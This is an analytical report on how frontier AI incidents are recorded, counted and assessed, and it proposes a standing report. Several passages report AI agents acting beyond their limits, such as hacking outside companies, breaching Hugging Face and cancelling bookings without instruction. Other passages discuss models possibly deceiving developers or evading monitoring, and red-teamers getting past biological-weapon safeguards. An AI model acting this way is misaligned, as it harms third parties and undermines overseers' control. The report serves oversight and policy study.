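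Some events are much more likely to be recorded than others. A chatbot's shocking answer to an American user will probably end up in a database if the screenshot goes viral. But if a credit-scoring model penalises everyone in certain postcodes in a country where few people speak English, it probably won't be recorded, because each victim sees only their own refused loan. According to TIME, even incidents that journalists cover don't always reach the AIID. An agent that breached its limits inside a developer's test environment might leave nothing for a journalist to find.

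McGregor hoped companies would contribute to a shared collection, since they know the most about what went wrong. Eight years later, they have not done so in the way he hoped. Like Hoefer, he thinks companies fear that a frank account would help the people suing them. In March 2026, a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial about social media addiction, while about 2,000 similar lawsuits were pending.

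He now advises companies to have their own lawyers turn incidents into engineering requirements without increasing their liability. This could make products safer, but outsiders would learn nothing from it. He advises governments to start by collecting security incidents, because they already have procedures for these and would meet less political resistance. A collection limited to security incidents might leave out the warehouse agent's e-mails.

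### Do company filings fill the gap?

Companies listed on American stock exchanges have to tell investors about important risks and may be liable for misleading them. Chincholikar and Chawla checked whether these companies' filings mention AI incidents. Of 1,389 AIID incidents dated 2019 to 2026, they could match 307 to 21 listed American companies. They searched each company's annual, quarterly and special reports for the 12 months after each incident.

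| Strongest disclosure found | Incidents |
|---|---|
| A description of the incident itself | 4 |
| A lawsuit or other legal consequence, without a specific description | 3 |
| General language about the same kind of technology or harm | 278 |
| Nothing related | 22 |

Companies gave investors substantial information about only seven incidents, or 2.3%. These tended to involve large losses or formal legal action. Zillow, a property company, reported an effect of about $304 million, and General Motors reported about $478 million at Cruise, its self-driving car business. Of the 278 general statements, only 84 matched both the technology and the harm. For example, after a chatbot incident, a company might warn about chatbots but mention a different danger.

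To check for missed disclosures, the researchers read all the relevant filings for 40 incidents in the bottom two rows and found none. They also compared severe incidents with minor ones, but seven disclosures are too few to show whether severity affects disclosure.

This doesn't mean the companies broke the law. They have to disclose what a reasonable investor would consider important, and an incident can be a disaster for one person without affecting the profits of a company as large as Alphabet. The sample is also narrow. Alphabet, Meta, Tesla and Microsoft account for more than three quarters of it, and the researchers had to leave out private companies.

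Allmendinger and colleagues studied a larger sample of 1,901 incidents and asked an easier question, whether the company had ever disclosed the relevant type of risk. For half the incidents, it had not done so by its next regular filing after the incident. Companies disclosed the risk type for 67% of system failures, such as errors and security weaknesses, but for only 2% of harms to society, such as disinformation. For example, Alphabet had warned investors about the type of risk involved when its Gemini chatbot told a student to die, but not about the type involved when changes to Google's search results cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60–80%.

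These general warnings have become much more common. The share of incidents involving a type of risk that companies never disclosed fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026. But companies reported only 33 of the 1,901 incidents, or 1.7%. This is close to Chincholikar and Chawla's 1.3% for descriptions of specific incidents, but both studies use the AIID, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they used separate data.

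Filings are an especially poor source for frontier AI. Allmendinger and colleagues linked OpenAI, one of the most important developers, to more incidents than any listed company except Alphabet, but OpenAI was private and so had no filings for them to search.

### A single form for several databases

Better reporting forms could reduce some of these problems. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 reporting schemes run by AI developers, security organisations and incident databases. The forms had between 7 and 53 fields. Three schemes let people report anonymously, and eight shared reports with other organisations. Many AI researchers didn't know which schemes existed. Someone who found a flaw in several companies' models might have to fill in a different form for each company.

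The forms also left out details that developers need to fix problems. Most asked only for the name of the model, but a developer also has to know which version was involved, how the person accessed it, and where they were. Claude, for example, could behave differently on Anthropic's website than inside another company's product.

Longpre and colleagues consulted 49 experts and built FLARE-AI, an open-source form for reporting AI problems. The reporter first answers a few questions about the type of problem, and the form then shows only the 17 to 30 relevant fields, six of which are compulsory. It produces a machine-readable report that the reporter can download or send to several developers, security organisations and databases at once.

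This compromise seems sensible, because people who report problems want a short form and the people who fix them want a long one. Sending an identical report to several databases should also make it easier to recognise that their entries describe one event. But FLARE-AI accepts reports of both incidents and flaws that haven't yet harmed anyone, so a count of its reports would mix the two. It also can't help when nobody outside the developer notices the problem.

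### How a count can triple while systems become safer

Even a database with no duplicates would be hard to interpret. Santoro's explanations for a rising count, namely more frequent failures, better reporting and wider use, fit into one formula:

recorded events = exposure × true rate × share detected and reported

In this invented example, one unit of exposure is 1,000 hours of agent activity.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
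|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 100 units | 200 units |
| True rate | 2 events per unit | 1 event per unit |
| Actual events | 200 | 200 |
| Share detected and reported | 10% | 30% |
| Recorded events | 20 | 60 |

The count triples even though the actual number of events stays the same and the rate halves. A journalist who saw only the last row would probably report that agents had become three times as dangerous.

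To correct this, an analyst needs to know the exposure and have some idea of how reporting has changed. Dividing recorded events by exposure without adjusting for reporting gives 0.2 per unit in the first year and 0.3 in the second, so the rate appears to rise by half when it has fallen by half.

Mengesha and colleagues name four problems with raw counts and propose a remedy for each.

| Problem | Remedy |
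|---|---|
| Analysts define the harm in different ways | Ask a precise question in a fixed form |
| More harmful systems look the same as more widely used ones | Estimate harm and exposure separately |
| Readers take missing data as a sign that nothing happened | Grade the evidence, and decline to answer when it is too weak |
| Totals are sensitive to biased reporting | Compare two periods instead of relying on either total |

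A precise question specifies who or what is at risk, what exposes them, which harm to count, and over what period. For frontier AI, it might be "In how many of one developer's agent runs with internet access did the agent contact an outside organisation without instruction each quarter?" Two researchers with the same logs should then get similar answers.

The evidence falls into four tiers. The best is direct measurement from an authoritative source. Santoro says this largely works only for self-driving cars, because American regulators can compare crashes with miles driven. In the second tier, analysts combine partial sources such as surveys and company statements. In the third, there are no useful figures, so they ask experts for a plausible range. In the fourth, the highest plausible value is more than 100 times the lowest, so they give no estimate. This may disappoint readers, but it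 is better than letting them assume the answer is zero.

Mengesha and colleagues' study of chatbots and self-harm is in the second tier. They started with an OpenAI figure that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. They combined this with estimates of how many Americans use chatbots to calculate that there were about 4 million such conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. They then used OpenAI's tests to estimate that the chatbot answered badly about 60% of the time until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October. This gave about 2.4 million bad answers in 2024 and 4 million in 2025.

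The number of bad answers rose by about two thirds, while the share of conversations with a bad answer fell from about 60% to 33%. The researchers call this pattern "mitigating", meaning that exposure is growing but each use is becoming less harmful. A pattern is "escalating" if exposure and the rate of harm both rise, "concentrating" if exposure falls while the rate of harm rises, and "receding" if both fall. The word "mitigating" could easily give false comfort, since 1.6 million more conversations went badly than in the year before. The researchers warn readers to look at the underlying numbers too.

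They also tested how much the result depended on their estimates by running simulations in which the harm figures could be wrong by a factor of two and the exposure figures by a factor of 1.5. The result was "mitigating" in 59% of the simulations, "escalating" in 10%, and unclear in the rest.

The totals are probably less reliable than the trend. The researchers assumed that all chatbots behave like ChatGPT, although other products, including some popular with teenagers, may be worse. OpenAI ran its tests on especially challenging conversations, so applying the results to every conversation probably overstates the number of bad answers. If these errors were about the same size in both years, they would mostly cancel out when the years are compared.

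That is a good reason to compare periods, but only while the errors stay the same. In the invented example, the reported share of events tripled, which made the comparison badly wrong. A famous lawsuit, a new reporting law or better search software could distort comparisons in a real database in the same way.

Mengesha and colleagues couldn't use the framework to classify trends in cyberattacks or deepfake scams, because criminals don't disclose their failed attempts. Control incidents should be easier to measure in principle, because a developer's logs can record the exposure and many of the breaches. A developer that searched its logs and published both figures could move the evidence from the bottom tier to the top.

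### Why recent months look safer than they were

Events can take a long time to reach a database. A student stabbed three boys in Zurich on 1 October 2024, but the AIID did not list the attack until September 2026, when he was about to stand trial and the indictment had revealed more about how he had used ChatGPT. The entry counts toward 2024, so that year's total rose almost two years after the attack. Late entries like this one keep changing the figures for past years in Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies*, which charts the AIID's yearly totals.

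If the median delay is 70 days, half of all events become visible within 70 days. If the delays are also exponential, half of the remaining events appear in the next 70 days, half of what is left in the 70 days after that, and so on. The share visible after t days is then 1 − 2^(−t/70). For every 100 events that will eventually appear, a reader would see:

| Time since the events | Visible so far |
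|---|---|
| 30 days | 26 |
| 70 days | 50 |
| 140 days | 75 |
| 365 days | 97 |

On a chart of these figures, incidents would appear to have fallen by almost three quarters in a year, even if the same number happened every month. A developer that introduced a safeguard two months ago could cite the chart as proof that the safeguard worked.

Epidemiologists have the same problem during an outbreak, because laboratories and hospitals take time to report new cases. They use older cases to estimate what share is usually reported by a given time, then divide the latest count by that share. If 26 events have been reported after 30 days, and 26% are usually reported by then, they would divide 26 by 0.26 and estimate a total of 100. This is a simple form of "nowcasting", or estimating the present from incomplete reports.

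The correction is less reliable when there are few events. If only five are visible after 30 days, the estimate is about 19, and one more report would raise it to about 23. The correction also assumes that people still report at the old speed. If a new law cut the median delay from 70 days to 35, about 45 of every 100 events would be visible after 30 days. An analyst who kept dividing by 0.26 would overestimate the total by more than 70%, and might conclude that the law had increased the number of events.

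Analysts also have to find the median delay, which is easy to underestimate. Suppose ten incidents happen on 1 January and become public after 10, 20, 30, 40, 60, 80, 120, 200, 300 and 400 days. The median delay is 70 days. But a researcher working on 1 April, 90 days later, can see only the first six, and their median is 35 days. If she used that figure, she would expect to have seen nearly half of last month's events when she had seen only about a quarter, so her correction would be much too small.

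The same bias affects real cases. Anyone who, in late 2026, calculated a typical delay from cases such as the Medicare breach and the Philadelphia tip would leave out every breach from that summer that was still secret.

One solution is to use only incidents that happened more than a year ago, since nearly all the reports that will ever arrive for them should have arrived by now. For frontier AI, this would mean measuring how quickly companies disclosed failures of models they may have since replaced. Statisticians can also include newer incidents by accounting for how long each one has had to come to light. A delay of 20 days could show up in an incident from last month or last year, but a delay of 200 days could show up only in the older one, so they give more weight to the long delays they see. This corrects for late reports, but not for incidents that nobody ever reports.

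## Which regular assessments of frontier AI risk already exist?

Incident databases depend on what journalists and volunteers happen to notice. Several organisations also publish regular assessments, in which experts review the research, test the models or explain what a developer knows about its own systems. Each of these assessments covers part of what a standing report would.

### Two international scientific reports

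The *International AI Safety Report* began with a request from governments at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England. The Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it, and a team of more than 30 people writes it. Advisers nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations comment on the draft, as do companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI, but the writers decide what to change. They make no policy recommendations, so the report is closer to the country information published by the European Union Agency for Asylum (EUAA) than to its guidance.

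The second edition (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) came out in February and uses evidence published before December 2025. That gap of about two months is short for a 220-page document, and much shorter than the IPCC's.

Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025, several developers released models with extra safeguards because their tests couldn't rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. They add that it is still hard to say how much the difficulty of obtaining materials holds people back. Because they are summarising published research, they can't rerun the companies' tests, and their report doesn't show whether an outsider with the same results would also have been worried.

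Bengio and colleagues use incidents mainly to illustrate types of risk. They call the harm from AI-generated scams and fake sexual images well documented, but say that systematic data on how common and serious it is are limited. They also conclude that current systems lack the capabilities for "loss of control", which they define as AI operating outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it. Their report came out months before the agent breaches of summer 2026, so it doesn't describe what those agents did. The breaches don't necessarily contradict its conclusion, because a company that finds and stops its agent has regained control.

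The 2026 edition is also narrower than the first. It leaves out bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects to focus on risks from the most capable systems, so readers can't follow those four subjects from one edition to the next. It does disclose the change, which the US State Department could have done more clearly in its 2025 human rights reports.

The *International AI Safety Report* published an interim update in October 2025 and argued that the field was moving too fast for one report a year, according to Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026). A Second Key Update followed in November (*International AI Safety Report*, 2025). The first update dealt mainly with new capabilities and the second with safeguards. The updates were sensible additions, but their timing was uneven. After the first edition in January 2025, readers waited nine months for any update, then received two updates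 and a new edition within four months.

The United Nations has a newer and broader project, a scientific panel to assess existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and effects. The General Assembly set out the panel's terms in August 2025. The panel has 40 members, who serve in a personal capacity, according to the United Nations. An analysis published by Fudan University describes their task as recording where scientists agree and disagree, so that governments have a basis for discussing policy.

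The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* came out on 1 July 2026, five days before governments met in Geneva for the first UN dialogue on AI governance. It covers seven domains, including the economy, human rights, security and child safety. As of December 2026, it was the panel's only full assessment. The next is due in time for a second dialogue in New York in May 2027, and the panel plans shorter briefs on fast-moving subjects in between.

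The panel's central warning is that safeguards can't keep pace with AI's growing capabilities. This collective expert judgment is useful to a minister who wants to know whether to worry, but it isn't a measurement that can be repeated in 2027 to see whether the gap has narrowed. The seven domains do not include incidents.

Treating the two reports as confirming each other risks what the EUAA calls false corroboration. Both draw on published research, and Bengio, who chairs the first, also launched the second with the journalist Maria Ressa. Both also argue that by the time the evidence is clear, it may be too late to act.

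### Two organisations that test models

Developers voluntarily give the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, access to their models, sometimes before release. Its staff test the models, so the institute doesn't have to rely on published research. Its first *Frontier AI Trends Report* appeared in December 2025 and brought together research on more than 30 systems, according to Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh's survey *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026). The survey, published eleven months after the report, mentions no second edition.

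The institute asked its own experts to get past the safeguards that stop models from helping with biological weapons. They succeeded with every system they tested, but the time they needed rose from about 10 minutes to more than 7 hours between two models released six months apart. A literature review could not have produced these figures, because measuring them required skilled people, permission to attack the models, and a record of how long the attacks took.

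Two models are too few to show how much safeguards have improved across the industry. An attacker also needs to succeed only once, and can then tell others how. But the number does show that a developer can make its safeguards much harder to defeat, which matters to a regulator deciding what to require. The institute's report covers controlled tests, so it can't show how often people get past safeguards in ordinary use.

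METR, an American nonprofit, tests models from several developers and adds results as it finishes them, so it has no fixed schedule or single cut-off date. Its best-known measure is the "time horizon". METR's staff give an AI agent many tasks, mostly in software, and estimate how long each would take a skilled person. They then work out the length of task at which the agent succeeds half the time. For example, if an agent completes 90% of tasks that take a person five minutes, 50% of those that take two hours, and 20% of those that take a day, its time horizon is two hours.

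A common scale lets readers compare models from different companies and years, which few other sources allow. But METR has revised the scale. It first put the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5 at 137 minutes. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), which added more long tasks, raised that to 214 minutes. A correction in March then cut METR's estimates for recent models by up to 20%. METR was right to make and publish these revisions, but a journalist who compared an old estimate for one model with a new estimate for another could mistake a change of method for progress.

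The measure is also least reliable for the most capable models. METR warns that estimates above 16 hours are highly uncertain because it has too few tasks of that length. A long time horizon doesn't necessarily mean high risk, either. An agent that can work alone for a day may cause no harm if its developer limits its access, while a weaker agent with access to a hospital's records could cause serious harm.

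METR's access depends on the developer. When METR evaluated GPT-5 in 2025, OpenAI let it read the model's reasoning and answered questions about training, but OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve METR's report before publication. METR also compares developers' safety policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which it first issued in 2024 and has since updated. The publication quotes the companies' promises side by side, for example on which capabilities would make them pause. An insurer could use it to see what a company has promised, but not whether the company has kept those promises.

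### What developers publish about themselves

Developers have the best evidence, and they publish more of it than they used to. When they release a model, most issue a "system card" describing its abilities, the tests they ran and the safeguards they added. System cards can appear in quick succession. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites three from Anthropic between February and April 2026, for Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos Preview. A system card is useful to a buyer choosing a model, but companies publish one when they have a product to launch, regardless of what else has happened since the last one.

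Anthropic's Risk Reports are closer to a standing report, because the safety policy the company adopted in February 2026 commits it to publishing one every three to six months. The same bibliography lists one for February 2026 and a second dated August.

In a 2025 pilot, for example, Anthropic assessed whether Claude Opus 4 might act on its own against the company's wishes in a way that contributed to a later catastrophe. Its staff argued that the model had no consistent dangerous goals, that it wasn't very good at hiding what it did, and that Anthropic's monitoring would probably catch it. They concluded that the risk was "very low, but not completely negligible". METR read a less redacted version and agreed with the conclusion, although it found some of the arguments weaker than others.

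This is more useful than an assurance alone, because readers can challenge each step. If an agent later escaped notice for two months, the claim about monitoring would need to be reconsidered. But Anthropic chooses which incidents to discuss and what to remove, and nobody can compare its conclusion with a rival's unless the rival answers the same question. Another company might also use "very low" to mean something different, unless both companies published a probability range with the term.

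Developers also report on people who misuse their products. The Future of Life Institute listed three such reports from OpenAI in 2025 (February, June and October) and two from Anthropic (March and August). Google published one in January. Meta issued quarterly reports on abuse of its social media platforms, but none on its frontier models. In its August report, Anthropic described a criminal who used Claude to steal data from at least 17 organisations and demand money for it.

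These reports help security staff recognise a new kind of attack. But the company chooses which cases to publish, and most of them make it look good because it has usually caught the criminal and closed his account. It has less reason to report that an agent broke into a government website on its own. The institute's review in late 2025 found no published framework for reporting serious incidents at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI. California's reporting duty took effect only weeks later, so those companies have since had to set up at least a basic procedure.

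### California's annual summary

California's summary will be the first of these publications to draw on incident reports that developers are legally required to file. SB 53 requires the Office of Emergency Services to send the Governor and the Legislature a report each year, beginning on 1 January 2027, with "anonymized and aggregated information" about the critical safety incidents it has reviewed since the last report. None had appeared by December 2026, and the law sets no deadline within the year, so the first could come well into 2027. The state's Attorney General has a similar duty to summarise reports from whistleblowers at AI companies.

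The law doesn't list what the summary should contain. The Office could give the number of incidents in each of the four legal categories, and perhaps how long developers took to report them. It must leave out anything that would compromise a developer's trade secrets or cybersecurity, or public safety or national security.

Anonymising the reports will be difficult because the group of companies is small. Suppose the Office reviewed three incidents, and in two of them a model had deceived its developer. If it published the month of each incident, reporters could probably guess the companies. If it published only the totals, readers couldn't tell whether both deceptions involved the same developer, or whether newspapers had already covered either one. As a result, an analyst who added the state's three incidents to a public database might count the same event twice. The Office will probably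 choose the totals, because that is the safer reading of its instructions.

The first summary could easily report no incidents, since officials said that even the Hugging Face breach fell below the state's threshold. Many people would then conclude that 2026 had been a safe year, when the zero would only mean that no incident met a narrow definition. The Office could prevent some of this confusion by also stating how many reports it received and how many it judged below the threshold.

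### Grading countries on their readiness

*Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, from November 2026, assesses how well prepared the governments of 24 countries are. It is the first in a planned annual series by the World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing. Zeng Yi of Renmin University and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge led the work. The report covers laws and institutions as of 31 August 2026, and actions such as investigations and emergency exercises since the start of 2024.

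Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh divide readiness into 22 indicators, such as national standards, independent checks on AI systems, and incident reporting. Each indicator has several yes-or-no questions, for a total of 130. Researchers answer them from public sources and record the document, its date and its web address. They use the answers to assign a grade of S (the highest), A, B, C or D. They start with the conditions for an S and work down until they find a grade whose conditions the country meets, rather than adding up points.

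For incident reporting there are six questions:

1. Is there an official channel for reporting AI incidents?
2. Does a law or formal rule require anyone to report them?
3. Does reporting cover near misses?
4. Are there formal arrangements for agencies to share the information or tell the public?
5. Have officials published a record of receiving or handling a particular incident since 2024?
6. Have officials responded to an incident in the country that appears in a public database?

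A country gets an A if the answers to questions 1, 2 and 5 are all yes. It gets an S if the answers to question 4 and to either question 3 or 6 are also yes. It gets a B for a yes to any of questions 1, 2 and 4, or to both 5 and 6. It gets a C for a yes to only one of questions 5 and 6. Five invented countries show how the grades work.

| Country | Arrangements | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Arda | Channel, legal duty, information sharing, a published case, and a response to an incident in a database. Near misses not covered | S |
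| Belmar | Channel, legal duty and one published case | A |
| Corin | Channel, legal duty, near misses covered and information sharing. No published cases | B |
| Dellia | A web form for reporting AI incidents | B |
| Estra | One published case | C |

Corin has a much better system than Dellia on paper, yet they get the same grade. The grading is designed to give weight to action, which is reasonable, since a law that nobody uses does little good. But Corin's officials may be handling incidents every week and keeping the files confidential, as California's law allows, and Corin would still get no higher than a B. Arda gets the top grade without covering near misses, even though the indicator's full name includes "near-miss sharing".

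The grades also depend on what counts as evidence. The researchers count state laws for the United States and EU regulations for France, Germany and Italy, so one EU law can raise three countries' grades. They don't count general cybersecurity rules that never mention AI, even if those rules would require a company to report a breach by an AI agent. When they find no evidence of an arrangement, they answer "no" but warn readers that it may exist anyway. Answering "no" in these cases probably favours countries whose governments publish a lot.

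Sixteen of the 24 countries got an S or an A for monitoring risks in general, but only seven did for sharing risk information across borders and six for incident reporting. Many governments therefore issue warnings and situation reports about AI without a proven way to hear about particular incidents. This gap is the report's most useful result, and it is so large that quirks in the grading probably don't explain all of it.

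A grade can't show whether the system works well, because it leaves out how long notifications take, what proportion of incidents companies report, and whether anyone reads the reports. It can also miss recent events. Australia is one of the 24 countries, but its government announced the Medicare breach on 24 September, more than three weeks after the cut-off date, so the announcement doesn't count as a published case. The practices that NIST, the NSA and CISA issued in October also came too late to count.

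Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh publish no overall score for any country and say that their results are not a ranking. This is a wise choice, because an overall score would hide the differences between a country that tests models well and one that mainly takes part in conferences.

Interviews could fill some of the gaps. An official might admit in an interview that her office has nobody to read the reports it receives, which no website would mention. Fathom, a nonprofit that campaigns for independent checks on AI, commissioned more than 50 interviews in early 2026 with regulators, companies and others in Australia, Canada, France, Singapore, the United Kingdom and Brussels. Its *What makes a country ready to govern AI?* (2026) says the interviews revealed a pattern consistent enough to assess across jurisdictions, but it gives no grades, so readers can't use it to check the larger study's grades.

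### What the publications leave uncovered

| Publication | Schedule | Evidence up to | Access to non-public evidence | Treatment of incidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *International AI Safety Report* | Annual, with occasional updates | November 2025 | Little: it summarises published research, though companies comment on drafts | Examples of each type of risk |
| UN panel | Annual | Before July 2026 | Little: it assesses existing research | Not one of its seven domains |
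| UK institute's trends report | First edition December 2025 | 2025 | Tests models, some before release | None: it covers controlled tests |
| METR's time horizons | Whenever METR finishes a test | Differs by model | Whatever each developer allows | None: they measure success on set tasks |
| Anthropic's Risk Reports | Every three to six months | Differs by report | Full, but Anthropic decides what to publish | Anthropic decides which to discuss |
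| California's summary | Annual from 2027 | The period since the last summary | Confidential reports from developers | Anonymised totals |
| Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh | Annual | August 2026 | None | Whether governments can receive and handle reports |

Governments already have two summaries of the science, and a third would add little. The British institute and METR measure what models can do, and the institute also measures how well safeguards hold. Anthropic explains why it considers its own models safe enough, and Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh compare governments. A new report could cite this work instead of repeating it.

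None of these publications is meant to give a sourced account of what went wrong across all the main developers in a given period. For example, the *International AI Safety Report* and the British institute's report came out before the Medicare breach happened, and the UN panel's report came out before anyone outside OpenAI could have known about it. Later editions may mention it as an example. California's summary may leave it out because nobody was hurt, and would not name OpenAI if it did include it. A buyer in Canada would have to piece together from news reports what the agent did, when OpenAI noticed, and whether other companies' agents had done the same.

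The same buyer would have even more trouble finding out how common such breaches are. Nobody regularly publishes each developer's incident count alongside the hours its agents worked, or tracks whether companies are getting faster at telling the people affected. None of these publications is responsible for revisiting an earlier incident when new facts emerge, or for presenting both sides when a developer and a victim disagree about what happened.

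## What should a standing report on frontier AI contain?

A country report has an obvious subject, because an officer who interviews a Syrian applicant looks up Syria. Among people who make decisions about frontier AI, a buyer would look up a product, a regulator would look up her own country, and an insurer would look up the kind of loss he covers. Whoever writes a standing report therefore has to decide what its chapters should be about.

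### One event in three countries

Suppose a company in California trains a model, and a company in Ireland runs it on its own servers as an agent that manages hotel bookings. The agent tries to clear an error message and, without being told to, cancels 4,000 reservations at a hotel chain in Kenya. Authors could file this event in four ways.

| Chapters by | Where the event would go | Who would have trouble |
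|---|---|---|
| Developer | Under the Californian company | The hotel chain, which has only ever dealt with the Irish company |
| Model family | With other events involving the same model | An investigator who suspects the Irish company's settings, which no other product shares |
| Type of risk | With other agents that did damage without instruction | A buyer comparing two models, who would have to search every chapter |
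| Jurisdiction | Under the United States, Ireland, Kenya or all three | A researcher counting events, who might count this one three times |

The events of 2026 suggest that the report should have a chapter for each type of risk. Models from Anthropic, Meta and Google all hacked outside companies during cybersecurity tests. The Associated Press reported that a startup called Irregular ran the tests and traced Meta's case to a problem with the test environment that Anthropic had disclosed a week earlier. If each developer had its own chapter, readers might think the three companies had made unrelated mistakes. They would be much more likely to notice the shared contractor if the cases were side by side.

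Organizing the report by type of risk isn't enough, because the buyer still needs to look up a model. The best solution is to give each event a single numbered entry, group the entries by type of failure, and add indexes by developer, model version and country. The country index should show separately where the developer trained the model, where a company hosted it and where the harm occurred, since a different authority may be responsible in each place. The report would then count the hotel event once, and the Kenyan regulator could still find it.

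Figures on capabilities and exposure should go in tables by developer and model version, because people measure them that way. This arrangement makes more work for the editors, who will sometimes disagree about an event's type. But misclassifying an event does little damage if readers can also find it through the indexes.

### Which systems belong in the report?

California and New York define frontier models by the amount of computation used in training. In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, Matias and Zhang (2026) argue that such a threshold can't account for agents. They would judge risk by how independently a system works, where people use it and which tools it has. They also want incident reporting to cover the whole supply chain, including companies that build products on other companies' models. Wider reporting matters most for open models, which people download and run where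 the developer can't see them.

They cite two main pieces of evidence. In June 2026, researchers at the University of Toronto showed that publicly available models running on local computers could power a worm, a program that spreads from one device to another. By early 2026, half of the AI agents people had downloaded were designed to work in unconstrained environments, and most of those could, for example, browse the web or control a computer. Neither finding shows how often such systems cause harm, but a report limited to the largest developers would be poorly suited to measuring this.

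The case for a narrow report is mostly practical. A few developers hold most of the records on frontier models, so the report's writers know whom to ask. For open models, they would have to rely on victims and journalists, and would have no measure of exposure. If they covered AI in general, they would also have to review the incidents involving licence-plate readers and fake images that fill the existing databases, and might have little time left for anything else.

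Matias and Zhang are still right that a strict limit would leave out events that matter. The false murder tip in Philadelphia came from Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's small, cheap models. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) predicts that many other models, including open-source ones, will soon be about as capable as those that broke into Hugging Face.

A sensible compromise would be to include an event if the model involved was among the most capable at some point in the previous two years, or if an agent of any size took significant action outside its limits and affected someone other than its operator. The two-year period is a guess, meant to keep a model in the report while people still use it. Unreleased models would count, since one of them did most of the damage at Hugging Face. The report would include incidents involving open models but wouldn't calculate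 an incident rate for them.

### The eight parts

Published proposals cover much of what a standing report needs. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) lists what developers should tell governments, other developers and independent experts. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) offers a form for reporting single incidents. The template below combines these with practices from other fields. "Synthesis" marks anything that doesn't come from a published proposal for AI.

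| Part | Purpose | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scope, cut-off date and changes since the last issue | Lets readers tell a change in the world from a change in the report | Synthesis, based on country reports |
| 2. Measured capabilities | Shows what models could do if nothing stopped them | Kolt and colleagues |
| 3. Incidents and near misses | Records what happened, to whom, and who was told | Kolt and colleagues; Perset and colleagues |
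| 4. Causes | Helps others prevent a repeat | Sidhu and colleagues |
| 5. Safeguards and how they performed | Shows which precautions worked outside a sales brochure | Kolt and colleagues |
| 6. Exposure | Turns counts into rates | Kolt and colleagues for collecting usage figures; publishing them is synthesis |
| 7. Confidence and disagreement | Shows how far to trust each claim | Sidhu and colleagues for marking uncertain facts; the rest is synthesis, based on climate and country reports |
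| 8. Known gaps | Stops readers from taking silence as good news | Synthesis, based on country reports |

The list of changes in part 1 should include corrections to earlier issues. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* describes how OpenAI updated its public account during the summer, for example by adding that its agents had used four accounts on outside services. The article sensibly argues that such changes are a problem only if the publisher makes them silently. Changes to categories should be disclosed too. If the report's writers split "agent failures" into two types, they should publish one issue with figures under both the old and new categories, so that readers can still compare years.

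For part 2, the authors can cite existing tests, but they need to give the exact model version and say whether its safeguards were on. Developers often switch safeguards off to test the limits of what a model can do. A reader who doesn't know the safeguards were off might think the model behaves the same way for customers.

Part 4 should separate what a system did from why it did it. Reporters using Sidhu and colleagues' form first describe the behaviour, then give suspected causes in another section. Investigators need technical evidence, such as logs of the agent's actions and changes to its permissions. They also need records from the organisation, such as who approved a test and which risks staff had accepted. If an agent deletes a customer's files, the logs may show that it had permission, but only the approval records will show that an engineer gave it that permission to save time.

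The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* summarises the questions METR wants an independent investigation to answer. They include whether the agent deceived anyone, whether several copies of a model colluded, whether training had rewarded the behaviour, and whether the developer's planned fixes would address the cause. METR accepts that answering them all could take months, and suggests a narrower investigation could establish the basic facts sooner. A standing report could publish those facts in one issue and the causes in a later one.

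For each incident, part 5 should list every safeguard that might have prevented it and record whether each one worked, failed, was off, or raised an alarm that people ignored. The remedy depends on which of these happened, since a company whose staff ignored an alarm doesn't necessarily need a better one.

Part 6 may meet the most resistance. Kolt and colleagues treat usage statistics as commercially sensitive, so they would give them only to governments. Publishing totals as ranges, such as "between 10 and 20 million agent hours", would reveal less to competitors and still let readers estimate a rate.

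Part 8 should name the developers that didn't answer questions, the countries where nobody looked for incidents, and the kinds of event that logs are likely to miss. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. A report built only from developers' automated alerts could therefore miss many incidents.

### Where the OECD's criteria fit agents badly

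The entries in part 3 need a standard set of fields, and the OECD's 29 criteria are the obvious place to start. Perset and colleagues began with 88 possible criteria from four sources: a scheme for classifying AI systems, the AI Incident Database, the OECD's own incident monitor and its portal for product recalls. They kept the 10 that appeared in at least three sources and added 19 that covered something the 10 missed.

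| Group | Number of criteria | What the reporter enters |
|---|---|---|
| Incident metadata | 9 | Title, description, the AI system's link to the event, submitter, date, countries, supporting material, system and version, developer or deployer |
| Harm details | 4 | Severity, type of harm, amount of harm, any unintended use |
| People and planet | 3 | Who was affected, effects on human rights, which of the OECD's AI principles are relevant |
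| Economic context | 4 | Industry, business function, critical infrastructure, breadth of deployment |
| Data and input | 1 | Any link to the training data |
| AI model | 3 | Any link to the model, usage rights, any interaction between AI systems |
| Task and output | 2 | The system's task, its maximum level of autonomy |
| Other information | 3 | Action taken, steps to reproduce the incident, anything else |

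These work well for a product with a fixed job, such as a program that screens job applications, but less well for the hotel agent. The reporter can say that the agent was highly autonomous, but there is no field for the limits it had or the tools it could use. If the Irish company had told the agent to ask before cancelling anything, the reporter would have to put that in the general description, where a researcher counting cases where agents broke their limits might miss it.

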